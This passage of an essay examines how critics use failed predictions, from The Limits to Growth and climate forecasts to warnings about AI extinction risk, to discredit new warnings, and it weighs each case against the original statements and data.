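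Lomborg dismisses the scenario defense as "sophistry" because people at the time plainly understood the book to be making predictions, and he is right that they did. *Time* magazine described dead factories and starving survivors as a "grim inevitability" if society kept its devotion to growth. A 1972 review in *The New York Times* summarized the message as "Either civilization or growth must end, and soon." The 1973 oil embargo then seemed to confirm the warning. *The Two Limits Debates* (Eastin, Grundmann and Prakash, 2010) argues that critics of the book "incorrectly portrayed it as a false prophecy", but also that alarming scenarios tend to make the public mistake model results for predictions.

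The predicted dates often become firmer in retelling. Lomborg said the collapse was due just after 2010, but admitted in 2012 that it might be too soon to call the prediction definitively false. A few months later, *Revisiting an alarmist classic* (2012), The Wilson Quarterly's summary of his article, described the world as "safely past its predicted expiration date". Supporters do this too. Obsant's *Limits to Growth was right about collapse* treats a good match with past data as proof of an event that hasn't happened.

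### What economists objected to

Economists mostly objected to the model itself, long before any of the dates had passed. Robert Solow (1973), in *Is the End of the World at Hand?*, argued that the collapse was closer to an assumption than a conclusion. If stocks are finite, the economy uses them at an increasing rate, and nothing slows consumption as they run low, then the system must crash, which is clear without a computer. In a real economy, he thought, a scarce material becomes more expensive, so people use less of it and find substitutes. Joshua Spodek's blog post *Finally, a critic of Limits to Growth who may have actually read it* reprints long passages of the article. Spodek admires the book and disagrees with Solow, but could not remember another critic who seemed to have read it.

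Solow wrote that pollution is excessive because factories and drivers don't pay for the damage they do, and that governments should tax or regulate it. He cited an estimate that an active cleanup would cost about 2% of national income by 2000. His main complaint about what he called the Doomsday school was that it distracted people from practical measures such as a tax on sulfur emissions.

Nordhaus showed how much depends on technical progress. In a simplified version of the model with no progress, output per person must fall, because a growing population shares a fixed amount of land and a shrinking stock of resources. He then added steady technical progress at a rate *h* and assumed that capital and labor could substitute for scarce inputs. Output per person now grows whenever

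h > 0.2 × n + 0.1 × μ

where *n* is population growth and μ is the share of remaining resources used each year. The 0.2 is the share of income that goes to land and resources together, and the 0.1 is the share for resources alone. With n = 1% and μ = 0.5%, progress has to exceed 0.25% a year. In developed countries it had historically been 1% to 2%.

World3 includes new technology mostly as one-time improvements, such as a doubling of crop yields. Continuing growth eventually overtakes any one-time improvement, so Nordhaus was unimpressed that the model still collapsed in all these tests. Resources' *Limits to the growth debate*, published four years after the book, also faulted the study for neglecting prices and for being "strikingly oblivious" to technology that already existed.

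Still, Nordhaus did not rule out collapse. If some essential input has no substitute, even perfect markets can't prevent decline. Neither his equations nor World3 can be used to determine whether such an input exists. He thought it reckless to dismiss the environmental worries of 1992 because earlier alarms had proved false, since past cries of "wolf" do not mean "that the woods are safe".

### Later tests against data

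Several researchers have since compared World3's scenarios with what happened. Graham Turner, of the Australian research agency CSIRO, did so using thirty years of data. *Update to limits to growth* (Herrington, 2021) reports that the data in his comparisons most closely matched a scenario that ended in collapse. Eastin and colleagues report a reevaluation in which the standard run was also more accurate than a run with generous assumptions about technology, which was too optimistic about food and industrial output.

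Herrington compared newer data with four scenarios. The two closest were a run with doubled resources, which ends in a pollution collapse, and a run with rapid technical progress, in which output declines without a collapse. The standard run was no longer among the best two. The scenario that fits best has therefore changed, although supporters often describe the studies as repeated confirmations of one forecast.

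These comparisons can show that the model reproduced several decades of growth, which many long-range models fail to do. Even Lomborg found its figures for population and industrial output only modestly off. But nearly all the scenarios show growth until the early twenty-first century and differ mainly in what happens afterwards. A good match up to that point is therefore weak evidence of whether a collapse follows, because almost any model that extended the trends of 1970 would have matched too.

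The book's resource projections are especially hard to check because its model, World3, tracks everything the world can ever use. That stock can only fall, whereas known reserves can rise as more is found. Lomborg points out that the book's graphs show resources falling while actual reserves have risen. His comparison is a fair criticism of the book's table of known reserves, but a much weaker one of World3.

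Nebel, Kling and colleagues (2024), in *Recalibration of limits to growth*, first published in 2023, went beyond comparing curves and used a computer to repeatedly adjust the parameters of the 2005 version of the model to fit real data. According to a commentary, *What the World3 recalibration proves, and the one thing it cannot*, they varied 35 parameters to fit eight data series. The model still overshoots and collapses in the coming decade, but most variables peak higher and a few years later than before the recalibration.

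This shows that the collapse does not depend on the numbers the MIT team chose in 1972. It doesn't answer Solow or Nordhaus, because they objected to the equations, and fitting new numbers to the same equations tends to reproduce the same behavior. So many adjustable parameters also make a close fit to the past easier to get and therefore less impressive.

The new run has the advantage of being easier to refute. If world industrial output and food production are still growing steadily in the late 2030s, nobody will be able to defend it by saying the timing was never meant to be exact.

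## How opponents of climate action use past failures

Opponents of environmental policy have been collecting failed predictions for more than thirty years. Ronald Bailey, a science writer at *Reason* magazine, published *Eco-Scam: The False Prophets of Ecological Apocalypse* in 1993. Bailey (2004) listed the book among his credentials in written testimony on science and public policy to a House subcommittee, along with posts at the Cato Institute and the Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI). The early examples came from Ehrlich and *The Limits to Growth*. Later writers added warnings about the climate itself, so they can now argue that climate scientists, as well as environmentalists, have a poor record of prediction.

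### The 2019 list

The best-known collection is CEI's *Wrong Again*, which Myron Ebell and Steven Milloy compiled in September 2019, just before a worldwide climate strike. Ebell ran CEI's energy and environment center, and Milloy was known for attacking what he calls junk science. The Washington Examiner's *Goose eggs* (2019) counted 30 predictions in the collection, by scientists, officials and public figures such as Al Gore and Prince Charles. Ebell and Milloy wrote that none of the apocalyptic predictions whose dates had passed had come true.

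A Washington Examiner headline, "No climate doomsday warning has come true", stretched a claim that covered only a selection of clippings. Ebell's column in the Examiner, *Environmental apocalypse predictions have failed for half a century* (2019), went just as far, saying that every prediction with a date attached had failed. A list compiled by looking for failures can't support either claim.

The economist Walter Williams made better use of the list. In a column for The Daily Signal, he asked readers how many restrictions and taxes they would have urged at the time to avoid the predicted calamities. Acting on a false alarm costs money and sometimes does much worse harm, as India's sterilization campaign showed. But ignoring a true warning is expensive too, and a list of false alarms leaves out those cases.

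Ebell and Milloy also stressed that many of the failed forecasters held respected positions in science and government. Whether this discredits climate science depends on what the forecasters originally said, which varies a great deal.

### What the original statements were

One popular example is a 1989 Associated Press story that opened with a senior UN official saying that rising seas could wipe out entire nations if people did not reverse the warming trend by 2000. Snopes' *Did UN Official Say Nations Would Vanish If Global Warming Not Reversed* (2019) identifies the official as Noel Brown, who directed the New York office of the UN Environment Programme and was not a climate scientist. Brown did make the statement, but 2000 was his deadline for action, like the five years in Thunberg's post, not the year in which countries would be under water.

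Snopes could not find the ten-year deadline in any UN report. The research behind the interview estimated how much land a given rise in sea level would flood. It estimated, for example, that a one-meter rise could flood 15% of Bangladesh, but it did not predict such a rise by 2000. Brown may still have been wrong, since nobody has shown that any country's fate was settled in 2000. But nobody could have shown his statement to be false at the start of 2001.

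Ebell's best anecdote is about James Hansen, the NASA scientist whose 1988 testimony to Congress put global warming on the front pages. Ebell says a reporter asked Hansen in the late 1980s what would look different from his Manhattan office window in 20 years, and Hansen replied that the West Side Highway would be under water. Skeptical Science's *Examining Hansen's prediction about the West Side Highway* quotes the reporter, Bob Reiss, who says he asked what would change in 40 years if carbon dioxide doubled. Reiss told the story correctly in a book but got the number of years wrong in a 2001 phone interview with *Salon*, and the wrong version spread. He had acknowledged the mistake by early 2011, eight years before Ebell repeated the wrong version.

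Hansen's actual prediction was for 2028, and it assumed that carbon dioxide would have doubled from its preindustrial level by then. That won't happen, because a doubling means about 560 parts per million and the air now contains roughly 430. The unmet condition doesn't make it a good prediction. Hansen was speculating for a journalist, but he later said he would not change anything he had told Reiss. His prediction was much more alarming than the sea level rise of 0.31 to 1.1 meters by 2100 that the first UN climate assessment projected in 1990.

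The forecasts of an ice-free Arctic did fail. Ebell cites a US Navy scientist who concluded that the summer ice would be gone by 2016. This was Wieslaw Maslowski of the Naval Postgraduate School, a qualified scientist working in his own field. He extended the recent rapid loss of ice volume into the future and allowed three years either way. Researchers call the Arctic ice-free when less than 1 million square kilometers of ice remains. About 4 million remained at the summer low point in 2016, and about the same in 2019, when his margin ran out.

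At the Copenhagen climate summit in 2009, Gore said that some models gave a 75% chance that the Arctic would be ice-free in summer within five to seven years. Maslowski, whose work he was citing, said he would never give such an exact figure. Ebell shortened Gore's statement to a prediction that the North Pole would be completely ice-free in five years.

Mainstream models, by contrast, tended to underestimate the loss of Arctic sea ice. *Arctic sea ice decline: Faster than forecast* (Stroeve and colleagues, 2007) compared the models used in that year's UN assessment with observations since 1953. Very few of the simulations showed the ice shrinking as fast as it had. Critics are right that an expert raised a false alarm about the ice, but it doesn't follow that Arctic researchers habitually exaggerate.

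Williams's column also cites David Viner, a climate researcher at the University of East Anglia who told a British newspaper in 2000 that within a few years winter snowfall would become "a very rare and exciting event". Heavy snow disrupted much of Britain in 2010. Viner was talking to a reporter, and he did say that heavy snow would occasionally return, but he was a specialist speaking about his subject, so Ebell and Milloy were entitled to count this as a failed prediction.

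One list of failed predictions used by opponents of climate action wrongly includes a 1974 warning about the ozone layer. Governments responded to the ozone problem with the Montreal Protocol of 1987, a treaty that phased out the chemicals responsible. This is one of the clearest cases of averted harm, and a success for the people who gave the warning.

### The ice age of the 1970s

Ebell gives particular attention to global cooling. He quotes a *Guardian* headline from January 1974, "Space satellites show new Ice Age coming fast", and a similar report in *Time* that year. He also notes that the climate scientist Stephen Schneider, later a prominent voice on warming, wrote a 1976 book about preparing for lower food production in a cooling world. He implies that the experts were once just as sure about cooling as they later were about warming, and deserve no more trust now.

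Journalists did not invent the idea of global cooling. The Northern Hemisphere had cooled slightly since the 1940s, and researchers knew that industrial haze reflects sunlight. In 1971 Schneider and his colleague Ichtiaque Rasool calculated that a fourfold increase in haze could lower the Earth's temperature by as much as 3.5°C, perhaps enough to start an ice age. Carbon dioxide has a warming effect, and scientists did not yet know which effect would be larger. Schneider soon concluded that their paper had overestimated the cooling from haze and underestimated the warming from carbon dioxide.

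To find out what climate researchers as a group expected, Peterson, Connolley and Fleck (2008) searched the scientific literature from 1965 to 1979 for *The Myth of the 1970s Global Cooling Scientific Consensus*. They sorted the papers by whether they pointed to future cooling, future warming or neither:

| What the paper expected | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling | 7 | 10% |
| Neither | 20 | 28% |
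| Warming | 44 | 62% |
| Total | 71 | 100% |

Peterson and his co-authors wanted to refute what they considered a myth, and they chose which papers to include and how to classify them. Other readers would probably classify a few papers differently. But warming papers outnumbered cooling papers by more than six to one, so a great many would have to be reclassified to show a consensus on cooling.

Global cooling was a minor episode in climatology, but journalists failed to report it that way, and someone who relied on magazines in 1974 would have had a badly distorted idea of what the field thought. Anyone who checked the research behind the headlines would have found more scientists worried about warming than about cooling, which is a good reason to check alarming headlines against the research.

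### Lomborg's column and the president's speech

Ehrlich's death in March 2026 gave columnists a new occasion to connect his failed famine predictions to climate campaigning, but the most widely reprinted version of the argument is older. Lomborg, the Danish critic of *The Limits to Growth*, published it in the New York Post in September 2025 as *Fearmongering predictions about climate change keep falling apart*. The *Jordan Times* ran a version in October, and a Swiss magazine ran another, *Apocalypse Not*, three months after Ehrlich died. Lomborg called environmentalists' extreme predictions "typically wrong" in the New York and Swiss versions and "consistently wrong" in the October version (Lomborg, 2025).

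Lomborg calls climate change a real challenge but argues that warnings about it repeat the exaggerations of the 1970s. He cites Ehrlich, *The Limits to Growth*, and a study of nearly a hundred doomsday forecasts that found every one whose date had passed to be false. He concludes that people should distrust "climate Armageddon" too. He favors government funding for research that would make clean energy cheap over rapid emission cuts.

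Lomborg also cites Maurice Strong, who chaired the UN's first environmental summit in 1972. According to Lomborg, Strong said the world had ten years to avoid catastrophe and thought doomsday "very probable" unless people ended destructive economic growth. Like Brown's statement, this seems to set a deadline for action but no date for the disaster. But economies have kept growing for more than fifty years, and doomsday has not come. Lomborg is less convincing when he says that the world "mostly ignored" *The Population Bomb*, because India sterilized millions of people a few years later.

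Some of Lomborg's evidence is about climate and doesn't need Ehrlich at all. He cites an analysis in which the world produces 51% more calories in 2050 than in 2010 without climate change, and 49% more with much worse warming than expected:

1.49 ÷ 1.51 ≈ 0.987

In that analysis, even severe warming leaves the world with only about 1.3% less food than it would otherwise have. If the figure is right, it is a good reason to doubt predictions of global famine, and that reason doesn't depend on the failure of the predictions in *The Population Bomb*. However, a global total doesn't show who would go hungry.

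He also reports that floods, droughts, storms and wildfires killed about half a million people a year in the 1920s and fewer than 9,000 a year over the past decade, a fall of 98%. The fall in deaths doesn't show whether the weather is becoming more dangerous, since people now have better forecasts, shelters and houses, and many survive because they were warned.

Eight days after Lomborg's column first appeared, President Trump made a much blunter version of the argument to the UN General Assembly. He called climate change the "greatest con job ever perpetrated on the world" and said that all the predictions by the UN and many others were wrong and came from "stupid people". He drew on the same set of examples, recasting Brown's deadline as a claim that nations could vanish within a decade and saying that people had warned of global cooling before they warned of global warming.

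In their Associated Press article *Trump called climate change a 'con job' at the United Nations*, Walling and Borenstein (2025) answered Trump's speech with evidence about electricity prices, coal, cows and the human cause of warming. They quoted his claim about predictions but did not check any of the predictions, although that claim is among the easier ones in the speech to test.

Charges like these have been common for decades. In *Challenging Global Warming as a Social Problem*, McCright and Dunlap (2000) analyzed 224 documents that 14 conservative American think tanks circulated between 1990 and 1997. About 71% criticized the scientific evidence for warming, and one recurring claim was that environmentalists and bureaucrats had invented global warming as a scare tactic. In *Computer-assisted classification of contrarian claims about climate change*, Coan, Boussalis and colleagues (2021)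 trained a computer model to sort the claims in about 255,000 documents from 20 conservative think tanks and 33 blogs, dating from 1998 to 2020. Attacks on the integrity of climate science and scientists were a main theme throughout, while attacks on climate policy and renewable energy became more common.

Neither study treats the argument from past failures separately. Coan and colleagues group the charge that campaigners, journalists or scientists are alarmist with the charges that they are wrong, political or biased. Their results therefore show that writers who oppose climate policy very often attack the people who give the warnings, but not how often those writers cite a specific failed prediction.

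### The retirement of RCP8.5

In 2026, critics gained a better example than most of those on the 2019 list, the emissions scenario RCP8.5. The 8.5 is the change in the Earth's energy balance, in watts per square meter, that the scenario reaches by 2100. To reach that level, its designers assumed a world with no climate policy, high population growth and about five times as much coal use by the end of the century, so that yearly carbon dioxide emissions roughly tripled. In 2013 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate research, estimated that this would warm the world by 4.3°C by 2081–2100, with a likely range of 3.2°C to 5.4°C.

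McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather (2026) explain in *Factcheck*, written for the climate website Carbon Brief, that RCP8.5's assumptions looked less strange when the scenario appeared in 2011. Over the previous decade, global emissions had risen by 30% and coal use by nearly 50%. Emissions roughly tracked RCP8.5 at first, but their growth then flattened, and over the past decade they have been closer to RCP4.5, one of the medium scenarios. Coal's prospects also got much worse. The highest scenario in the set that Van Vuuren and colleagues published in April 2026 reaches about 3.3°C of warming by 2100.

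Detlef van Vuuren, who helped lead the work on both sets, told Yandell of FactCheck.org that the revision was like a car journey. A driver might allow for a traffic jam at the start, but later knows whether there was one, so the range of possible arrival times narrows.

The scenario designers had to drop the most hopeful futures as well as the gloomiest, so being too gloomy was not their only error. The lowest new scenario peaks at about 1.7°C, because emissions haven't fallen fast enough to keep warming below 1.5°C throughout.

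In his post of 16 May, Trump mentioned only the top end and attributed the change to the UN's "TOP Climate Committee", presumably the IPCC. McSweeney and colleagues note that the IPCC does not develop or own climate scenarios and had not called any of them wrong. An international group of modelers designs them, and the IPCC assesses the research that uses them. When Yandell asked the White House about the post, a spokeswoman replied that climate activists continued to be "Wrong! Wrong! Wrong!" and the president "Right! Right! Right!"

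In September, Trump extended the comparison to artificial intelligence, according to *Trump Compares AI Warnings to Past Climate Fears* (Walker, 2026). In a post on 23 November, he again called the scenarios "debunked", a claim that Yandell corrected, and added that there would be "No more catastrophic predictions". *'GONE! GONE! GONE!' Trump posts baffling climate rant saying science was 'withdrawn'* (Raw Story, 2026) ridiculed the post but repeated one of his mistakes by stating that the IPCC had retired RCP8.5 in May.

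The critics still have a fair complaint about the people who presented RCP8.5 as "business as usual", and van Vuuren himself told Carbon Brief that it had "never been a likely outcome". A White House order of May 2025 correctly criticized presenting RCP8.5 as a likely outcome as misleading, which was a narrower criticism than Trump made in his posts. The policy scholar Roger Pielke Jr. has complained for years about the many studies and frightening headlines that presented it that way. NewsBusters' *AP Fact-Checker Condemns Trump For Celebrating Demise Of Climate Alarmism He Cited* (2026) makes the complaint about Seth Borenstein of the Associated Press, who criticized Trump's post in May. The conservative media watchdog says Borenstein had himself accepted the worst case in 2011.

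Climate scientists also objected. Hausfather and colleagues recall that two of them wrote in *Nature* in 2020 that researchers should stop treating the worst case as the most likely one. The correction was useful, but it came nine years after the scenario appeared.

Some officials have tried to use RCP8.5 to discredit climate warnings well beyond the studies that misused it. In 2025 the US Department of Energy published a report to justify rescinding the endangerment finding, the legal basis for American limits on greenhouse gases. More than 85 scientists responded that the report treated scenarios like RCP8.5 as failed predictions to argue that the risks were exaggerated. The Environmental Protection Agency rescinded the finding in February 2026, but said it was no longer relying on the report.

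Dropping the scenario doesn't rule out severe warming. Hausfather and colleagues give a central estimate of 2.8°C for the new medium scenario, with a 5th-to-95th percentile range of 2.1°C to 3.7°C and about a 2% chance of at least 4°C. Under the new high scenario, warming by 2150 roughly matches that under the old RCP8.5. Van Vuuren told Yandell that temperatures in the past few years had risen much faster than in the scenarios. Nobody yet knows why, but if the climate is more sensitive than modelers thought, even lower emissions could bring dangerous warming.

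### How the temperature projections turned out

In October 2022, the conservative commentator Charlie Kirk said of climate environmentalists that "not a single one of their predictions ever come true". Hugo (2022) rated this false for PolitiFact in *Many climate predictions do come true*, citing the pace of global warming, among other evidence. Scientists have published projections of global temperature since the 1970s, so there has been plenty of time to check them.

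Hansen, whose remark about the highway Ebell ridiculed, also published formal projections in 1988. They covered three scenarios with different amounts of greenhouse gases and other influences on the climate, which scientists call forcings. The middle one, Scenario B, warmed by about 0.28°C per decade, which was clearly too fast. But it also assumed stronger forcings than the world went on to experience. RealClimate (2018), a blog by climate scientists, estimated that matching the real forcings would reduce the trend by 20% to 30%:

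0.28 × 0.8 ≈ 0.22°C per decade

0.28 × 0.7 ≈ 0.20°C per decade

RealClimate calls the corrected result "remarkably close to the observations". Even without the correction, all three of Hansen's scenarios were more accurate than a forecast that temperatures would stay at their 1964–1983 average. That forecast is easy to beat in a warming world, but it is roughly what someone who dismissed Hansen's warning altogether would have predicted in 1988.

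Skeptics may feel that correcting the forcings afterwards is cheating, because a similar correction could excuse any failed prediction. It would be cheating if the question were whether Hansen had foreseen the world's emissions.

Adjusting Hansen's forecast for actual emissions is fair if the question is how strongly the climate responds to a given amount of greenhouse gas. Hansen had to guess what people would emit, but his model calculated the response, which governments need to know when they choose how much to emit. The model was probably still somewhat too sensitive, with 4.2°C of eventual warming for a doubling of carbon dioxide.

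In *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2019) also compared past predictions with what happened, using 17 projections from models published between 1970 and 2007. Ten were consistent with the warming that followed, and 14 were after the researchers allowed for differences between the assumed and actual forcings. The researchers are climate scientists assessing their own field, but unlike Ebell and Milloy, they did not choose predictions according to whether the predictions had come true.

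It is too early to judge long-range sea level projections in the same way. The first IPCC assessment's central estimate was a rise of 0.66 meters by 2100 under high emissions, and the fifth, in 2013, gave 0.74 meters. Snopes quotes Hausfather on their similarity. The estimates show that the scientific view was fairly stable and never close to the drowned nations people read into Brown's remark, but their agreement doesn't show that they are accurate.

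Accurate predictions of global temperature don't guarantee accurate predictions of harvests, migration or deaths. Those depend on how people respond, which Ehrlich misjudged, and the models in these tests don't calculate them. Lomborg mostly doubts predictions of this kind, and the models' record on temperature can't settle those doubts. That record does contradict Trump's claim that all the predictions were wrong.

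## How skeptics of AI risk use past failures

In the 2020s, skeptics applied the argument from past failures to the researchers and executives who warn that artificial intelligence could escape human control and kill everyone. Some cite other people's failed predictions, usually Ehrlich's, while others say the AI field has already raised false alarms. A field's own record is better evidence about its warnings than Ehrlich's record is, so the second claim deserves a closer check than it usually gets.

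### Yudkowsky as the new Ehrlich

In March 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher who had warned about superhuman machines for some two decades, wrote in *Time* magazine that building one would most likely kill everyone on Earth. Pessimists Archive, a project that collects old panics about new technology, replied the same week with *Is AI Fear this Century's Overpopulation Scare?* (2023). It opens with the line "Sometime in the next 15 years, the end will come," then attributes it to Ehrlich.

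Pessimists Archive infers that Yudkowsky will prove as wrong as Ehrlich because it considers them the same kind of person, with respectable company and too much invested to admit a mistake. Its strongest argument is a question from Stewart Brand, a former supporter of Ehrlich, who asked how many years the world has to go on not ending before a forecaster concludes that his reasons were wrong. Yudkowsky deliberately does not say when superhuman AI will arrive. That may be honest, since nobody knows, but it also means there is no date by which his forecast can be shown to be wrong.

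The essay quotes him giving children conceived in 2022 "a fair chance" of living to see kindergarten. Those children are now three or four, and the oldest will reach kindergarten age in late 2027. If they all start school, that won't show he was wrong, because he gave them a fair chance of doing so.

Yudkowsky is less fatalistic than Ehrlich, who announced that famine would come whatever anyone did. Yudkowsky wants governments to track sales of AI chips and destroy rogue data centers from the air. Pessimists Archive is appalled by these proposals, yet it says both men think people can do nothing but wait for death. Its essay also quotes Yudkowsky's sentence in *Time* without the condition "under anything remotely like the current circumstances".

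Pessimists Archive also makes arguments that don't depend on Ehrlich. Yudkowsky compares fighting a superhuman AI to a child playing a chess engine, and the essay objects that chess, unlike the real world, is a closed game that a computer can practice millions of times. It also doubts that more intelligence keeps yielding more power, or that anyone was close to building a superhuman AI. A reader replied that the chess objection explains why chess engines came first, but not why general intelligence should never follow. These are the questions that matter, and Ehrlich's failed famine predictions don't help answer them.

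A cruder version of the charge is that the people warning about AI are the same ones who warned about climate change. Dossier's *The Same Prophets Who Sold You Climate Doom* points out that Bill McKibben, who wrote an early popular book on global warming in 1989, signed a 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI. The heads of the leading AI companies also signed it, and they had never predicted that global warming would drown cities.

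### Coffee, trains and electricity

Other skeptics argue from the history of technology. By early 2024, a thread by the technology writer Daniel Jeffries was circulating on X that compared fear of AI with old fears of coffee. Scott Alexander, a blogger who takes AI risk seriously, spread it further by attacking it on Astral Codex Ten as the "coffeepocalypse". The argument is that people once feared coffee and coffee turned out to be fine, so AI will be too. A stronger version would be that respectable people see almost any new thing as a threat, so their alarm is weak evidence of danger.

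Coffee is an odd example of a failed warning. Jeffries wrote that kings and queens saw coffeehouses as breeding grounds for revolution, and they were right. The English crown tried to close the coffeehouses in December 1675 but gave up within two weeks, and people who met in coffeehouses later helped organize the revolutions of 1688 and 1789. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, also objected to the drink itself, arguing in *AI #45* that most coffee drinkers would be better off without it.

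In December 2024 the venture capitalist Sarah Guo told a *New York Times* conference that people had once seen trains, electricity and much else as "the end of the world". Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse, a writer who is worried about AI, looked for people who had thought so. She found Victorian doctors who speculated that the speed and jolting of trains caused "railway madness", and New Yorkers furious about overhead wires after an electric shock killed a lineman in public view. She found nobody who expected either technology to end the world.

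Ben Landau-Taylor, who regards AI doom as the latest in a long line of false prophecies, examined the same period in *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, published in Palladium, and also found no popular fear that technology would destroy civilization. The closest example he found was the "coal question", a worry among intellectuals that Britain's industry would run out of coal, which hardly reached the public. He dates the popular fear to the years just after the First World War. Both writers therefore think Guo's history is wrong, although they disagree about AI.

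The Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, is a better match, because some people did think it would destroy the Earth. In 2008 a man in Hawaii sued to stop it, fearing that it would create a black hole. Physicists replied, almost unanimously, that it was safe. Hastings-Woodhouse says that when she first became worried about AI, she searched hard for a similar consensus that it was safe, and that there isn't one.

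### A century of alarm

An Issues & Insights editorial of 11 September 2026 dismissed Coxon's warning because experts had issued so many like it. The best version of this argument is that dire predictions take little effort to make and attract attention, so people will keep making them whether or not anything is wrong.

The editors make two of their examples sound more definite than they were. Coxon posted that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" by the end of the decade, but the top of the editorial quotes Coxon as saying "AI can kill us all". Carter warned that the world could use up its proven oil reserves by the end of the 1980s if demand kept growing by 5% a year, and the editors leave out that condition. They also rebut his warning with the 28% rise in American reserves, although it was about world reserves, which have more than doubled and would have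 been stronger evidence for their case.

A week later, Mueller argued that alarm on a cosmic scale is a permanent habit and only its object changes. In his account, people feared world war, then the rise of Japan, then China, then terrorism, and as each of these fears faded, the alarmists were left with AI.

Some of the failed prophecies Mueller cites were partly right. Stanley Baldwin predicted that the next war would wipe out European civilization. Mueller links this prediction to chemical weapons, which armies hardly used in the Second World War, but the longer quotation in Palladium shows that Baldwin was talking about aircraft. He was right about the bombing, which destroyed much of London, Dresden and Tokyo, but European civilization survived. Landau-Taylor estimates that the war killed about 7% of Europe's population, roughly the same share as the Thirty Years' War.

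Mueller also approvingly quotes a newspaper editorial saying that society can restrain a dangerous innovation once it decides to. If such restraint is why nuclear war never came, some of the alarms may have helped people decide on it, and he should count those as cases of averted harm.

Mueller's sharpest point is that a warning stated as a probability is hard to prove wrong. Morgenthau said that nothing could prevent a third world war, and every year without one made him look more foolish. People who warn about AI today speak of a 10% chance that it will wipe out humanity within ten years. If humanity survives to 2036, Mueller writes, they can claim to have been 90% right.

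The arithmetic supports him. Suppose someone starts out thinking it equally likely that the true chance is 10% or 0.1%. After ten years of survival, that person's confidence in the 10% figure should be:

(0.5 × 0.90) ÷ (0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.999) ≈ 0.47

If a reader thinks it equally likely that AI has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within a decade and that it has no chance, a decade without one lowers the reader's confidence in the 10% estimate only from 50% to 47%. That does little to discredit the warner or vindicate the skeptic. The estimate has to be judged by the reasoning behind it, and Ball complains that nobody seems curious about how Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who put the chance at 10% or more, arrived at his.

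Landau-Taylor's version of the argument is the most careful. He says serious thinkers first show that a catastrophe is possible in principle. A few of them then describe it happening within a decade or two, using looser assumptions that they carefully label as such, and journalists and novelists repeat the scenarios without those labels. The public loses interest after twenty or thirty years, usually without anyone having refuted the warnings.

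He tells readers to look for a weak point in the jump from "possible" to "soon". One of his examples is a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster, on when transformative AI might arrive. To simplify the analysis, the report assumed a path that Cotra called relatively unrealistic. He concludes, reasonably, that people should judge each prediction on its technical merits and insist on a complete argument. His history is less reliable as a list of failures, because it includes the pollution crisis, which he says industry solved after most wealthy countries made the solutions compulsory.

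The weakest version I have to set beside his comes from a Washington think tank.

*AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), lists the population bomb, peak oil, the energy crisis and the zombie apocalypse among catastrophes that never occurred. But the world had two energy crises in the 1970s, and the zombie apocalypse was never a serious prediction. The article says the question is not whether the people warning about AI are right, "since they are not", and then discusses why they make these warnings.

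### What the AI field's own alarms predicted

The best-known supposed false alarm in AI is GPT-2. In February 2019 OpenAI announced this text-writing model but released only a small version, because it feared that people would use the full one for fake news, spam and impersonation. It released larger versions in stages and, after a nine-month delay, the full model in November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse. Critics still cite GPT-2 as a harmless toy that OpenAI thought was too dangerous for the public. But OpenAI had feared ordinary misuse, not extinction, and had called the staged release an experiment that might be a mistake.

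In its pause letter of March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak signed it. No laboratory paused, and the stronger models that followed have not ended civilization. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers’ Playbook* complained that the letter had no clear argument or analysis of trade-offs, only rhetorical questions, such as whether to develop nonhuman minds that might "outnumber" and "outsmart" us. That complaint is fair, but it is hard to show that a letter made of questions made a false prediction. The signatories did think the next models were risky enough to justify a pause. Whether they were wrong depends on how large the risk was, and the lack of a disaster so far is only weak evidence against a small risk.

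Critics have a better case about proposed rules. Regulators often sort models by the number of arithmetic steps, called floating-point operations or FLOP, used to train them. In 2023 The Future Society, an AI policy nonprofit, put models trained with 10²³ to 10²⁶ FLOP in a class that could pose an existential risk if seriously misaligned, meaning if they pursued goals their makers did not intend. It wanted outside audits and the withdrawal of any model that developers could not prove "absolutely trustworthy". Meta had already let anyone download a model above the lower limit, and people have since used it and many larger ones without disaster.

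Techdirt's *2024* (2024), a review of the year that describes an "AI panic" and the backlash against it, treats the European Union's AI Act and California's vetoed bill SB 1047 as cautionary tales. The AI Act sets extra duties for models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and SB 1047 would have required safety plans for very expensive models above 10²⁶ FLOP. Neither threshold is a prediction that models above it would be catastrophic. Mowshowitz has joked that critics treat a proposal to post a lookout as a false cry of "wolf". Still, a threshold that catches harmless models does impose burdens, and The Future Society's lower limit was clearly too low.

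### The search for a falsified prediction

In late 2024 Hastings-Woodhouse tried to find out whether advocates of AI safety had made any specific predictions of catastrophe that proved false. She checked five accusations that they had cried wolf, including one in *Forbes*, and none cited such a prediction. She then asked on Twitter for examples of such predictions.

Nobody sent an example that met her standard. The replies led her to The Future Society's threshold, which she thought was a mistake but not a prediction. They also led her to a claim that StopAI, a protest group, had said any model above 10²³ FLOP risked sudden extinction, and later removed this from its website. She couldn't verify the claim, but called it the most straightforward example of crying wolf and asked critics not to judge the whole movement by its fringe. In the comments, other people who worry about AI pointed to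 a popular account that sensationalizes research, though they disagreed about whether one of its posts was misleading.

Her method had limits, most of which she acknowledged. Fewer than 10,000 people saw the request, and most of her followers already agreed with her. Her high bar also excluded warnings that gave no date or only a probability, so her search was bound to miss the vagueness that annoys Mueller and Pessimists Archive.

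It also omits two older failures that belong in the records of people who warn about AI. Around 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky argued that nanotechnology would probably arrive by 2010 and destroy humanity by default, as the researcher Ben Garfinkel recalled in 2022. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI who later became one of its most prominent critics, said that AI would outperform radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten, and that people should stop training them. In 2025 American hospitals were still short of radiologists. Neither man was predicting an AI catastrophe, but both made confident predictions that were too early.

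### Forecasts whose dates moved

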